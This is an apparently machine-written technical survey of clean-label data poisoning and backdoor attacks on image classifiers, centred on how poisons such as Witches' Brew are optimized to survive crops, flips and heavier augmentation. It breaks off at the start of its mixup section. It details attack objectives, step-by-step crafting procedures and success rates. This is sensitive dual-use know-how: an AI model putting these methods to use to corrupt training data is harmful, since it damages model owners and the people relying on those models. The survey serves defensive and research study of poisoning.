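# Data poisons crafted to survive data augmentation

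## Poisoned training data, augmentation and the attacker who plans for it

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some training examples, called poisons, and the victim unknowingly damages the model by training on them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, whose training sets often come from the open web, where anyone can post a picture. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an attacker could leave poisoned images online and wait for a data-collecting bot to pick them up.

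Data augmentation is a routine step in training image classifiers. Each time the training program loads an image, it makes small random changes, such as cropping the edges, mirroring the picture left to right, shifting it by a few pixels or adding noise. A mirrored cat is still a cat, so the model trains on more varied images than the dataset contains. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that augmentation raised the test accuracy of a common network, ResNet-18, from 87.1% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

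Many poisons consist of faint perturbations computed pixel by pixel, and random changes to the image, such as crops and flips, often ruin them. Augmentation can therefore seem to be a defense that takes no extra effort, even though it wasn't designed for security. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) argued that stronger augmentations work as a defense, including mixup and CutMix, which combine several images into one. But an attacker who expects crops and flips can look for a perturbation that still works after them, and it is unclear how much protection remains then.

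### What the attacker wants

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by goal into targeted, backdoor and untargeted ones.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one test image, leaves it unaltered, and tries to make the victim's model misclassify it. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner that passes one specific bag as safe. The scanner works normally on every other bag, so routine validation doesn't detect the attack.

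Shafahi and colleagues built such poisons by "feature collision". Let $f(x)$ stand for the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, $x^*$ for the target image and $b$ for an ordinary image from the class into which the attacker wants the target to fall. The poison is

$$p=\arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(x^*)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The second term keeps the poison looking like $b$, so a human gives it $b$'s label. The first term moves it next to the target in the network's internal representation. When the victim retrains the last layer to classify the poison correctly, the decision boundary shifts to put the poison in $b$'s class, and the target tends to end up there too. On a dog-versus-fish task with only the last layer retrained, a single poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials. That set-up favored the attacker, since the layer had more weights than there were training images and could memorize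 any labels for them. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisons and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

A backdoor is learned misbehavior that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. It works on any image that carries the trigger, but the attacker has to add the trigger to the input at test time as well as poison the training set. For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. For targeted poisoning, it is the share of trials in which the target receives that label. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) gives a current version of the threat model, in which the attacker controls a fraction of the training data but nothing else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the finished model.

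Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model bad at everything. Its best-known modern form is a privacy tool. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed that people add faint "error-minimizing" noise to their photographs before posting them. The noise drives the training loss on each image towards zero, which leaves little for the model to learn from the picture itself. A ResNet-18 trained on a fully perturbed CIFAR-10 scored 19.93% on clean test images, compared with 94.77% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The "attacker" here is a person protecting their own data, and the "victim" may be a company that scraped it. The paper assumes that the owner cannot change the noise once the photographs are out, while the trainer can then choose any training recipe, including any augmentation.

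### Limits on the poisons

Without restrictions, an attacker could easily carry out targeted poisoning by inserting the target image with the wrong label and letting the network memorize it. Most of the attacks below are therefore clean-label, meaning that each poison's label still looks correct to a human. Clean-label attacks also suit an attacker who has no access to the labeling process, because an honest reviewer will supply the label the attack needs. Many backdoor attacks are not clean-label. The one in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, for instance, changes each poison's label to the target class.

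To keep a poison looking natural, researchers cap the change to any pixel at a perturbation bound, ε. They write it as a fraction of 255, the top of the usual brightness scale, and commonly choose 8/255 or 16/255. The bound is worth checking before trusting a success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some supposedly clean-label attacks visibly damaged the pictures, including a feature-collision image of a cat that was no longer recognizable as one. Limiting feature collision to 8/255 cut its success rate from 92% to 7%. The success rate of a clean-label backdoor attack fell from 86% to 10% when they tightened its bound from 16/255 to 8/255.

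The other limit is the budget, the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, usually 1% or less for targeted attacks. Unlearnable examples are the exception, since they normally cover the whole set. The percentage alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and grew the training set from 500 images to 50,000, the clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from about 6% to 92%, while that of convex polytope, which surrounds the target in feature space with several poisons, fell from 100% to 26%. Even 1% may be more than an attacker can alter in scraped data. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who controls a tenth of one class controls 0.01% of the whole.

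### Two optimizations, one inside the other

The attacker chooses the perturbations, then the victim trains, and only the trained model decides whether the attack has worked. This gives a two-level optimization problem, which Geiping and colleagues write down for targeted poisoning. With the victim's augmentation added, it reads

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^*,\theta(\delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(t(x_i+\delta_i),\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

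Here $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss (a measure of error), and $\delta_i$ the perturbation on training image $x_i$. No pixel of $\delta_i$ may exceed ε, and $\delta_i$ is zero for every image outside the budget. The right-hand side is ordinary training, in which the victim draws a random transformation $t$ from some distribution $T$ each time an image is used and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The left-hand side is the attacker's aim, which is to make the trained network give the target $x^*$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. For a backdoor, the outer loss covers many triggered images. For unlearnable examples, the attacker wants the loss on clean test images to be as high as possible.

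Nobody solves this exactly for a deep network, because the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through the victim's entire training run. Practical attacks use shortcuts, such as gradient matching, which the next section covers. They also need a surrogate model, which the attacker trains or downloads to stand in for the victim's unknown network. A poor surrogate makes the attack much less likely to succeed. When Schwarzschild and colleagues built feature-collision poisons on one architecture and tested them on another, only 4% succeeded.

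The victim also chooses the distribution $T$, and the attacker has to guess it. An attacker who leaves $t$ out of the problem is in effect guessing that the victim uses no augmentation.

### Why a shift of one pixel can matter

Shifts, flips and crops only move pixels around or average them, so $t(x+\delta)=t(x)+t(\delta)$. The network therefore receives the perturbation as $t(\delta)$ instead of $\delta$. An attacker who ignored augmentation tuned $\delta$ to the network's weights with each value in its original place.

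A four-pixel example shows the effect. Suppose a linear score has weights $(3,-1,2,-2)$ and the attacker wants to maximize it by changing each pixel by at most 1. The victim may shift the image circularly by one pixel, moving the last pixel to the front.

| Perturbation | Score, unshifted | Score, shifted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | −2 | 6 | 2 |
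| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first perturbation matches the sign of every weight and gets the highest possible score, 8. One shift lines up every value with a weight of the opposite sign, which changes the score to −8. Shifting doesn't change the flat perturbation in the last row, so it scores 2 both times. If shifted and unshifted images are equally common, no perturbation within the bound averages more than 2. To survive the shift, the attacker gives up three quarters of the original effect.

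Resizing also damages the poison. After a crop, the program usually stretches the image back to full size by averaging neighboring pixels. Averaging each pair of neighbors turns $(1,-1,1,-1)$ into zeros but leaves $(1,1,1,1)$ unchanged, so fine, rapidly alternating patterns are damaged most.

A real network is less brittle than four fixed weights, partly because convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position, but early poisons still fared badly. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced several attacks from 2018 and 2019 without augmentation, then added random crops and flips, along with pixel normalization and the SGD optimizer, two other standard practices, where these were missing. Over 100 trials each, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, that of an early hidden-trigger backdoor from 69% to 11%, and that of the clean-label backdoor from 86% to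 1%. The clean-label result is the most informative because that victim trained from scratch on the poisons. For the other two attacks, augmentation was applied during an earlier pre-training stage, so part of the drop may come from a more robust model rather than from changes to the poisons' pixels.

More recent work also finds that augmentation helps against attacks that aren't designed to survive it. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) planted a small L-shaped mark as a backdoor trigger and reports that augmentation "significantly improves the position of the defender". With augmentation off, an analysis of the trained model showed a noisy copy of the mark in exactly its original place.

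### Optimizing for the average image

The standard way to plan for random changes comes from attacks on finished models, where the attacker perturbs a test input and leaves the training data alone. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted perturbations that would survive changes of camera angle, lighting and noise. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimizes the average result over a distribution of transformations instead of the result on one fixed image. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a handful of random draws at each step gives a usable estimate:

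$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,[f(t(x))]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_k(x)).$$

In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the unshifted score is the weight vector, $(3,-1,2,-2)$. The gradient of the shifted score is $(-1,2,-2,3)$, the same weights reordered to match the pixels' positions before the shift. The average of the two gradients is $(1,\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$, so EOT sets the first, second and fourth pixels to 1. The third pixel does not affect the average score, so the last two rows of the table tie, but setting it to 1 makes the two scores equal.

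The calculation requires differentiable augmentation, which lets gradients pass back to the original pixels. This is easy for crops, flips and shifts, because each output pixel is a fixed weighted average of input pixels once the random draw is made. Other operations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. The usual workaround is to run the real operation forwards, then compute the gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this method to get past a JPEG-based defense in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, so the lack of a useful gradient does not by itself make a transformation a safe defense.

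EOT works very well on models that are already trained. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues perturbed 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. As in the toy example, the attacker generally needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of transformations. The method also has no guarantee of working outside the chosen range, and some transformations defeat it completely. For example, replacing every pixel with a random value destroys the perturbation, along with everything a model could learn from the image.

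Crafting a poison is harder than making the turtle, which could be optimized against a fixed network. The poison has to survive the transformations and also steer a network whose weights keep changing during training. EOT's success at test time therefore shows that attacks can in principle survive random transformations, but it doesn't show how much those transformations weaken a poison.

The poison may also affect the augmentation itself. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag (2026) used a generative model to augment public datasets of 3D scans for self-driving cars. The poisoning carried over into the augmented data and disrupted the classifiers' decisions.

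### Adversarial training

Augmentation picks its changes without regard to the model. Adversarial training picks the worst ones it can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\eta,\theta),\,y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the trainer alters every image at each training step, making small changes that raise the loss and clipping the total change η to the bound. The model then learns from the altered images. Mądry and colleagues meant this as protection against perturbed test inputs. It matters for poisoning because the trainer's changes can be as large as the poisoner's and can push the other way. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) showed that adversarial training breaks the protection that error-minimizing noise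 provides, because the noise keeps the loss low only on the images as published, and the trainer's perturbations raise it again. Adversarial training is slow, because every step requires computing new perturbations, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Crops and flips raise accuracy, which is much of their appeal as a defense.

### How much the attacker knows

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defense is fully specified, with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that anyone proposing a defense must try to attack it this way, and one of their cases shows why. A published defense randomly resized each test image and randomly padded it with zeros. The strongest attack its designers tried left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy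 to 0%, even though the attacker knew only the distribution of sizes and paddings, not the particular draw.

A poisoner who knows the exact augmentation knows $T$ in full, including how often and how strongly each change occurs, but cannot see the victim's random numbers. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) assumes an attacker of about this strength, who knows the training procedure, the architecture and the defense but cannot influence the initial weights or the sampling of training batches.

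More often, an attacker knows only the family of augmentations. Nearly everyone who trains image classifiers uses crops and flips, so an attacker can safely assume those, but may guess the crop size or the frequency of flips wrong. Such errors can change which perturbation is best. Suppose the victim in the four-pixel example shifts only one image in ten. The fragile perturbation $(1,-1,1,-1)$ then averages 6.4 and is again the best choice, while the safer $(1,1,1,1)$ still averages 2.

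An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's augmentation can only hope that the poison survives it, and some poisons do. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) tested its untargeted poisons against several augmentations that were not used in crafting them, and none restored the victim's accuracy to that of a model trained on clean data. Stopping an attacker who knows nothing about a defense is much weaker evidence that it works than it looks, because the test leaves out attackers who would adapt to the defense.

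Testing against adaptive attacks doesn't guarantee that a defense will hold either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses against perturbed test inputs. The researchers who proposed these defenses had tested almost all of them against adaptive attacks, but attacks better fitted to each defense defeated all thirteen. A defender has to rule out every method, including those nobody has invented yet, because an attacker needs only one that works.

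A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, such as a maximum number of altered training images, can change a given result. Crops and flips are uncertified, so the only evidence of how well they protect a model comes from attacks that people have already tried.

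## Witches' Brew: gradient matching with augmentation inside the optimization

Feature collision places a poison near the target in the network's feature space, which only helps while the layers stay roughly as they were when the attacker computed the poison. If the victim trains from scratch, the layers change and the collision mostly disappears. Witches' Brew instead optimized how each poison changes the network's weights during training. It applied random crops and flips during that optimization so that the effect would survive the victim's augmentation.

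The MetaPoison attack had already succeeded against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 by simulating several steps of the victim's training on each of 24 surrogate networks. According to Geiping and colleagues, it used as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Their own attack, Witches' Brew, needs one trained surrogate and about one epoch's worth of computation.

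### Imitating the target's gradient

The gradient of the loss contains one number per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Suppose the attacker could insert the target $x^*$ into the training set with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Training on it would contribute the adversarial gradient

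$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^*,\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big),$$

and the weights would move towards giving $x^*$ that label. A clean-label attacker can't insert it, but an image affects the weights only through its gradient, and a correctly labeled image can have a similar one. The attacker therefore takes $P$ training images that really do belong to class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and perturbs them until their summed gradient,

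$$g_{\text{p}}(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(t_i(x_i+\delta_i),\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

points the same way as $g_{\text{adv}}$. Here $t_i$ is the random transformation applied to poison $i$. The quantity to minimize is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_{\text{p}}(\delta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{p}}(\delta)\|}.$$

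The cosine distance between the gradients is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. If the victim takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against $g_{\text{p}}$, the loss on the mislabeled target changes by about $-\alpha\langle g_{\text{adv}},g_{\text{p}}\rangle$. So when the angle between the gradients is below 90 degrees, the step makes the attacker's label more likely, even though the target is not in the training set.

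The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, which varies so much during training that a poison can't match it at every stage. When Geiping and colleagues matched the gradients exactly, using squared distance, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Squared distance worked better only in very thin networks.

### The optimization, step by step

1. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate, freezes its weights $\theta$ and computes $g_{\text{adv}}$. The target is not transformed, because the victim will classify it as it is.
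2. The attacker picks $P$ training images from class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and gives each a random starting perturbation within the bound ε.
3. For each poison, the program draws a random translation, a crop and possibly a horizontal flip, and applies them to the image and its perturbation together.
4. The surrogate processes the transformed poisons, and the program sums their gradients and computes $\mathcal{B}$.
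5. The program differentiates $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to the perturbation's pixels, going back through the network and then through the transformation. Since $\mathcal{B}$ is itself built from gradients, this means taking a gradient of a gradient.
6. A signed Adam step updates the perturbation. Adam is a common optimizer that smooths its steps by averaging recent gradients. The signed version uses only the direction of each pixel's gradient and ignores its size.
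7. The program projects the result back within the bound, which means clipping any pixel that has changed by more than ε.

Steps 3 to 7 run 250 times, with new random transformations each time. The attacker does eight such runs, each starting from fresh random perturbations, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. Restarts help because the objective has many local minima, and they take little compute because the attacker can compare the runs without training a victim.

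Gradients have to pass through the crop in step 3, so Geiping and colleagues used bilinear grid sampling. For each output pixel, the program finds the point in the original image that should supply its value. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones.

Suppose an output pixel maps to column 10.3 of the original, exactly on a row. Its value is then 0.7 times pixel 10 plus 0.3 times pixel 11. The gradient is passed back with the same weights, so if the derivative of $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to the output pixel is 2, pixel 10 receives 1.4 and pixel 11 receives 0.6. After a flip, the gradient goes to the mirrored columns. A pixel that the crop cut off receives no gradient on that draw, but a later draw will probably include it.

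Witches' Brew uses expectation over transformation with a single random draw per poison at each step. Because the draws vary, changes that help in most image positions build up, while the optimizer repeatedly makes and reverses those that help in only one exact position.

### When does alignment poison the victim?

Geiping and colleagues give a condition under which ordinary training also lowers the adversarial loss. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ for the loss on the mislabeled target, $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the victim's training loss and $\gamma_k$ for the angle between their gradients at step $k$. Assume that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is bounded below and that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant $\Lambda$, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $\Lambda$ times the distance the weights move. The victim uses plain gradient descent with step sizes $\alpha_k$. If

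$$\alpha_k\Lambda<\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)\|}$$

for some fixed $\beta<1$, then the step lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. If $\cos\gamma_k$ also stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ tends to zero. (The paper's statement has the ratio of norms upside down. Its proof gives the version above.)

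The inequality compares two effects of a training step. To first order, the step lowers the adversarial loss by $\alpha_k\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\cos\gamma_k$. Curvature can add back at most $\tfrac12\alpha_k^2\Lambda\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$. If the cosine is positive, the first effect is larger than the second for small enough steps.

The result is weak because a vanishing gradient means only that training has reached a flat point of the adversarial loss, where the model could still label the target correctly. Convergence also requires step sizes that don't shrink too quickly, a condition the statement leaves out.

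The strongest assumption, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training. The attacker aligns them at a single set of weights, those of the trained surrogate, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through many others. $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ also covers the whole training set, most of which is clean. With 1% of the data poisoned and batches of 128 images, an average batch contains 1.3 poisons.

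The evidence for this assumption is empirical. Geiping and colleagues tracked the average cosine in each epoch for a poisoned and a clean ResNet-18. In the clean network it was mostly negative after the first phase of training, so normal training pushed the target away from the attacker's label. In the poisoned network it stayed positive. Fowl, one of the attack's designers, describes the same measurement a little more cautiously in the dissertation *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning* (2022), reporting that the alignment is positive after a small number of epochs. The convergence result allows the alignment to start late, but nothing guarantees that another target or network will behave the same way.

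Yang and colleagues later found that only about 8% of 500 gradient-matching poisons were responsible for the attack's success when the victim trained from scratch. The attack still worked with just those roughly 40 images, but failed when they were removed and the other 460 were kept. They attribute this to the perturbation bound, which prevents most images from being changed enough to match the target's gradient. During training, the gradients of the effective poisons moved towards the target's and away from one another's, which left them isolated. Yang and colleagues used this in a defense that drops isolated examples as training proceeds.

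### How much the augmentation mattered

The central experiment used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, with 500 poisons (a 1% budget) and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target, classes and images to poison. For each, they computed one poisoned dataset and trained eight new victim models on it.

| Surrogates | Attacker optimizes through augmentation | Victim augments | Success rate | Standard error |
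|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% | 12.3 |
| 8 | no | no, as printed | 78.75% | 11.8 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% | 6.1 |

The attack succeeded on 26 of the 80 victims when only the victims used augmentation, and on 73 when the attacker planned for it. The second result is less than one and a half standard errors below 100%, so ten cases are too few to tell whether augmentation still gave any protection.

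The standard error in the second row is close to the maximum possible for ten cases with this average. This suggests that augmentation stopped the attack almost completely for some targets and hardly at all for others. A defender can't know in advance which kind of target an attacker will choose.

The eight-surrogate row lists a victim that doesn't augment, but a single surrogate already succeeded every time against such a victim, and eight should not do worse. According to the caption, optimizing through augmentation can also replace an eight-model ensemble, which makes sense only if both methods faced the same victim. The most likely explanation is that the row is misprinted and its victim did augment. If so, the ensemble raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%, while optimizing through augmentation raised it to 91.25% with much less computation. The table doesn't have enough information to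 confirm this, so the 78.75% is not firm evidence about ensembles.

The table also omits the case where the attacker plans for augmentation but the victim uses none. In the four-pixel example, making the perturbation robust to a shift removed most of its strength on the unshifted image. This experiment doesn't show whether Witches' Brew loses strength in a similar way when the victim doesn't augment.

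The victim's augmentation was mild. The training program flipped half of the images, padded each image with four pixels of zeros on every side, and cut out a random 32×32 window, which moved the picture by at most an eighth of its width. It didn't change colors, blur images or mix them. In the stated threat model, the attacker doesn't know the victim's augmentation, but in the experiments both sides used shifts, crops and flips, so the 91.25% success rate is for an attacker who used the same kinds of augmentation as the victim.

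Simulating the victim's randomness can also work against other defenses. Differentially private training adds random noise to the victim's gradients so that no single image has much influence. With this defense, Geiping and colleagues could reduce the attack's success rate below 15% only by losing more than 20 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then gave the attacker the noise level and had it add fresh noise to the poison gradients at every step. They report that even this naive change was a good counterattack.

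### Feature collision under the same conditions

To test whether older attacks would do as well if they were also optimized through augmentation, Geiping and colleagues kept their procedure, augmentation included, and changed only the objective. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. Bullseye polytope, a refinement that places the target near the center of the poisons in feature space, succeeded 3.75% of the time. MetaPoison, run as its own full method, reached 42.5%. In a small six-layer network with a bound of 32/255, feature collision reached 52.5% and bullseye polytope 78.75%. Optimizing through augmentation keeps a perturbation working after a crop, but it can't help much if the perturbation stops working once the victim retrains the whole network.

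Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attacks on a common benchmark. When victims are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 500 images by at most 8/255 and uses a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The victims are a ResNet-18 and two architectures the attacker hasn't seen, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, all trained with random crops and flips. A second test uses TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 250 poisons and a VGG16 as both surrogate and victim.

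| Attack | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.33% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0.67% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.33% | 44% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 1.00% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2.67% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | 26.0% | 32% |

On CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew was the only attack that succeeded more than rarely. On TinyImageNet, bullseye polytope did better, with 11 successes in 25 trials against 8 for Witches' Brew, but that is a small difference for so few trials.

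The older attacks failed here for several reasons, including the smaller bound, the unfamiliar architectures and training from scratch. In separate tests on the attacks' original set-ups, convex polytope's success rate fell from 88% to 19% under standard training with crops and flips, a larger drop than feature collision's. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image at test time instead of changing the poisons, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time, so an attack can also fail if the attacker can't control exactly how the target will appear.

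The 26% also roughly replicates the result of Geiping and colleagues, who ran the same benchmark themselves and got an average of 29.67%. The two teams were not fully independent, since Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland worked on both papers.

### Transfer to VGG11

The success rates behind that average varied widely by victim architecture. With one ResNet-18 as surrogate, Geiping and colleagues succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 victims and 36% of MobileNetV2 victims, but only 8% of VGG11 victims. Using four surrogates raised the ResNet-18 figure to 55%, but the VGG11 figure was still only 7%. Mixing architectures raised success against VGG11 to 35%, using six surrogates, two of each architecture.

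All these victims used the same crops and flips, so augmentation can't explain why the attack worked less well on VGG11. But an attacker can deal with an unknown architecture the same way as unknown augmentation, by optimizing the poisons over more of the options the victim might use.

### Poisoning ImageNet

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning it with MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Gradient matching took less than four hours, because the attacker can download a trained surrogate and has to process only the poisons.

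On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training set, or about 640 images, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 succeeded in 80% of cases against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. That is eight networks out of ten, since training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute and each of the ten cases had only one victim. The victims were again trained with only flips and crops, using 28 pixels of padding on a 224-pixel image, the same proportion as on CIFAR-10. Many ImageNet recipes crop more aggressively, cutting out a region of random size and resizing it to fill the frame.

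The attack can work even if the victim collects only some of the poisons. In five ImageNet runs, it succeeded every time when the victim trained on a random half of the data, and three times out of five with only 30%. The poisons barely change overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, comparable networks scored 92.25% without poisons and 92.12% with them.

The hardest test was Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a classifier on uploaded images without revealing the network or the training recipe. Geiping and colleagues uploaded one poisoned version of ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 32/255, and had the service train five models. The attacker's label was among the top five guesses for the target in all five models, but it was the top guess in only one. The other experiments counted only the top guess, so by their standard the success rate was 20%, with a bound four times as large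 as 8/255. The unknown augmentation may have contributed to this result, as may the unknown architecture.

### Later tests under heavier augmentation

Witches' Brew has become a standard attack for testing other methods. Armory, a toolkit for evaluating robustness, includes it as a ready-made scenario, documented in *Witches' Brew Poisoning*. The public code library *data poisoning* offers gradient matching alongside feature collision, MetaPoison and others. Two later projects ran Witches' Brew, or a close variant, against vision transformers. These networks split an image into patches, and their standard training recipes use much heavier augmentation than crops and flips.

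Peery (2023), in the University of Oregon undergraduate thesis *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested Witches' Brew on DeiT, a relatively small vision transformer, during fine-tuning. The attack was ineffective with DeiT's standard training recipe. Peery attributes this to the architecture as well as the recipe, so augmentation is only part of the explanation. Witches' Brew picks the images to poison at random, but Peery made the attack stronger by picking those with the largest gradients. This eventually led to successful attacks on a small DeiT fine-tuned for CIFAR-10.

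*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) offers a more controlled comparison. It uses gradient matching to help dataset owners find out who has trained on their data. The owner creates ten secret keys, each an image of random noise paired with a randomly chosen label, and perturbs 0.1% of ImageNet, by at most 16/255, so that a model trained on the data will tend to give the keys their secret labels. To test a suspected model, the owner shows it the keys and counts a hit whenever a key's label is among the model's top ten guesses out of 1,000 classes. A model that never saw the perturbed data has a 1% chance of a hit on each key, so three hits from ten keys would happen by luck about once in 9,000 tests.

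The optimization follows that of Geiping and colleagues, but it averages the gradient over several random augmentations of each image at every step and penalizes changes that a person could see. The trainer of the suspected model corresponds to the victim in a poisoning attack.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested what happens when the owner guesses the trainer's augmentation wrong. They compared a simple augmentation recipe with 3-Augment, a 2022 recipe for vision transformers. 3-Augment makes each image gray, blurs it or solarizes it (inverts its bright pixels), and also applies color changes and flips. All the models in this comparison were DeiT-small networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

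| Owner optimizes through | Trainer uses | Secret label is the top guess | Secret label is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple recipe | simple recipe | 57.5% | 100% |
| 3-Augment | simple recipe | 1.7% | 15% |
| simple recipe | 3-Augment | 2.5% | 32.5% |
| 3-Augment | 3-Augment | 10% | 87.5% |

Guessing the wrong augmentation recipe weakened the poison, whether the guess was too heavy or too light. Optimizing through the heavier recipe, 3-Augment, did not make the poison work under the lighter one, probably because 3-Augment grays, blurs or solarizes every image, so the owner had never tuned the perturbations to plain ones. An attacker can't assume that a poison optimized for the strongest augmentation will also work under weaker ones.

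The heavier recipe still weakened the poison when the owner knew it exactly. The secret label was the top guess for 57.5% of keys when both sides used the simple recipe, and for 10% when both used 3-Augment. Targeted poisoning depends on the top guess, so this suggests that heavy augmentation hinders even an attacker who knows the recipe, at least on this network and with this budget. It matters less for dataset owners, because they can gather evidence from the top ten guesses over several keys. Combining the results of four trained models with Fisher's method gave a probability of about $10^{-60}$ of doing as well by chance.

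Changing the architecture also made the method less effective, as it had with VGG11. When the owner used the simple recipe and the trainer used 3-Augment, up to 60% of the labels appeared in the top ten predictions if the surrogate and the trained model were different DeiT models. Only about 10% did when one was a DeiT and the other a ResNet, in either direction.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tried ordinary test images as keys, which are closer than noise images to what a poisoner usually wants misclassified and to the original Witches' Brew task. With 3-Augment used in both crafting and training, the secret label was never the top guess, and it reached the top ten for 27.5% of keys. Augmentation is one possible reason. Another is that the keys had to share the budget, so each had at most about 130 perturbed images, compared with some 640 for the single target in Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet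 test. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned, Geiping and colleagues found that splitting the budget lowered success from 90% for one target to 36% per target for four. The penalty on visible changes probably also weakened the perturbations.

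## Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp against an attacker who expects them

Crops, flips and color changes alter one image at a time, while mixing augmentations combine several training images, so a poison reaches the network blended with other pictures or with a piece missing. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, by Eitan Borgnia and colleagues, tested these augmentations against Witches' Brew, both with an attacker who didn't expect them and with one who did.

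### How the augmentations work

Mixup replaces a training image with a weighted average of two images and averages their labels with the same weights. The $k$-way version averages $k$ images:

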